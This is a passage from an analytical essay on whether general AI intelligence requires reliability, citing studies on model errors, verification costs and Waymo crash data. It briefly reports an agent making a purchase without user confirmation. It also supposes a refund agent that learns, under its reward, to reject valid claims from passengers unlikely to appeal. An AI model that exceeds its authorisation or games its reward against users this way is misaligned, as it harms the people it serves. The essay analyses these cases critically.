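The argument from evidence depends on whether models make the same kinds of errors as people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. A short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. The paper uses the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that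 a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly without understanding the concept.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. They also misclassified just over a quarter of the examples they were given, compared with the half expected from guessing. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

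These models are long obsolete, and the inference depends on the assumption that anyone who can define a concept can use it, which Mancoridis and colleagues build into their definition of a keystone. That is plausible for a rhyme scheme, but many people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to notice it in a story. Testing people on the same tasks would show how much of the gap is specific to models.

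People and machines can also differ in how closely their errors follow difficulty. On 25 letter-series puzzles, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that one person's success declined fairly smoothly as the puzzles got harder, while a computer program's success fluctuated. The program was more capable overall but less general. On 140 simple learning experiments, however, basic learning programs were more general than people, so erratic errors on easy tasks are not a fixed feature of machines.

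Readers of Daily Nous made similar points. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected that models make completely different mistakes from people. Another commenter said that a philosophy professor could roughly predict which questions she would get wrong, but that a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. That overstates the unpredictability, since GPT-5-mini did much better on the questions it chose to answer than on the ones it had skipped. The refund tests support the comment better, because most agents' confidence hardly helped to identify their failures. A third commenter, David Duffy, compared models' errors to those of people with memory disorders, who may invent memories without losing their general intelligence.

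Behaviour can suggest intelligence where there is none. The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived an old objection to the Turing test, that a large enough table of questions and answers could in principle handle any typed conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table would also be perfectly consistent. Reliability can therefore strengthen the evidence for intelligence in a system whose workings are roughly known, but it isn't sufficient.

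Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, goes further and argues that the known mechanism, next-token prediction, is enough to explain what language models do. If so, even a model that never made a mistake would give no evidence of general intelligence, and reliability would be irrelevant. That is hard to accept, because a full account of how neurons fire would presumably explain what people say without mentioning understanding, but it wouldn't show that they understand nothing. Researchers can also know the training objective without knowing which methods the network has learned for meeting it. Bergen makes this point when he says there is no detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

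### The argument from use

1. An AGI can do most of the work that people do, without supervision.
2. Unsupervised work is acceptable only if serious failures are rare.
3. So an AGI's serious failures must be rare.

Premise 1 comes from definitions like the one in OpenAI's charter, which mentions autonomy and economically valuable work. Chen and colleagues reject it, arguing that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked a question. But they assume the oracle's answers are accurate. An oracle that was often wrong, and gave no sign of when, would be a much less convincing example of intelligence, so the comparison is a stronger argument against requiring autonomy than against requiring reliability.

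For premise 2, Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that assist a person from agents that act alone. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. When an agent acts alone, nobody catches its errors first. Their examples of such errors include OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous systems. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten could be a good assistant but unfit to work alone.

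Machine-checked mathematics is the main counterexample, because a proof checker can reject a model's failed attempts without anyone having to read them. More generally, suppose a check costs k per task and catches every error, and an error that gets through costs c. If the model fails on a share q of tasks, leaving out the check is cheaper only if

q < k / c

If it costs an airline $2 to have a clerk check a refund handled by an AI agent, and an undetected error costs $200, the airline should stop checking only when the agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests. If an undetected error costs $20,000, the limit is 0.01%. When a check costs almost nothing, as with a formal proof, it is worth keeping however good the model gets, and the model can fail often without doing harm.

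However, the results of many tasks are hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their own tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The reviewers caught the failures, but reviewing a research paper takes an expert a lot of time. If checking a result takes as much effort as producing it, an agent whose every result needs checking saves no effort.

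With checking, the argument from use still requires the whole system, including its tools, to be reliable, but not every model inside it. An unreliable model combined with a proof checker, for example, is a reliable system. If the checker is software, the system can work alone and satisfies premise 2. If the checker is a person, that person does part of the job, so the model hasn't met premise 1.

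### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Another objection is that reliability is not a separate requirement, even if all three steps are correct. A model that always succeeds is automatically consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence. On this view, developers only need to keep making models more capable.

Rabanser and colleagues reply in an appendix that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect. They note that a classifier that never errs also treats every group equally, but nobody concludes from this that fairness needs no separate measurement. They add that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so accuracy on current tests is likely to stay well below 100%.

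The fairness comparison is a good one. The point about harder benchmarks is less relevant to AGI, because definitions based on human abilities refer to a fixed range of tasks, and a model doesn't get worse at handling refunds when it is tested on a new set of research problems. If capability keeps rising, a model could become nearly perfect at everything ordinary people can do while still failing erratically on problems that defeat nearly everyone. Those failures would not be a reason to deny that it is an AGI.

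But a model that is accurate on a test can be inaccurate in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when Epic validated it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A buyer who measured only its capability, on Epic's own data, would have seen no problem. Greater capability probably does make models more reliable eventually, but only tests under realistic conditions can show whether it has.

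Some unreliability may be useful. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and that training a model to be consistent may discourage the exploration that leads to new strategies. Variation helps the erratic agent in the earlier example, which solves 88% of tasks at least once in four runs, while the steady agent stays at 60%. An ideal system would vary its attempts when someone can select among them and behave consistently when every attempt matters.

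### How reliable is enough

Chen and colleagues write that any exact threshold for general intelligence is "inevitably arbitrary". For practical use, the natural standard is the error rate of the people who would otherwise do the job. Driving is one of the few jobs with enough data to apply this standard.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) describes Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. California still barred them from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars kept giving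 more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Kapoor and colleagues give resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of defending the status quo at the expense of progress. The injury figures support them for city streets, where a ban that moved trips to human drivers would probably increase injuries. The freeway decision is easier to defend, because an average over all driving is weak evidence about construction closures, which are a tiny part of that driving.

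Human drivers differ, so a confusing road closure will mislead only some of them. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so the next closure of that kind could cause many of them to fail at once. Rare accidents are also hard to rule out. By the 3/n rule, even 270 million miles without a particular kind of accident would show only that it happens less than about once every 90 million miles.

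California restricted the cars where they had failed and let them keep running elsewhere, as an airline might stop its agent from handling group bookings. The regulator also cared about where errors happened and what kind they were, so matching the average human error rate was not enough. The same would apply to an AGI, but its range of work would be so wide that nobody could list all the conditions in advance.

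Waymo's cars also show that reliability and generality can come apart. They cause far fewer injuries than people do, but they only drive.

Reliability also doesn't ensure that a system is trying to do what its users want. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its users don't share. Suppose an airline rewards its refund agent for keeping payments low, and the agent learns to reject valid claims when the passenger seems unlikely to appeal. Making this agent more reliable would cost passengers more money, because it would reject these claims more consistently, however passengers worded them, and predict more accurately which passengers would give up.
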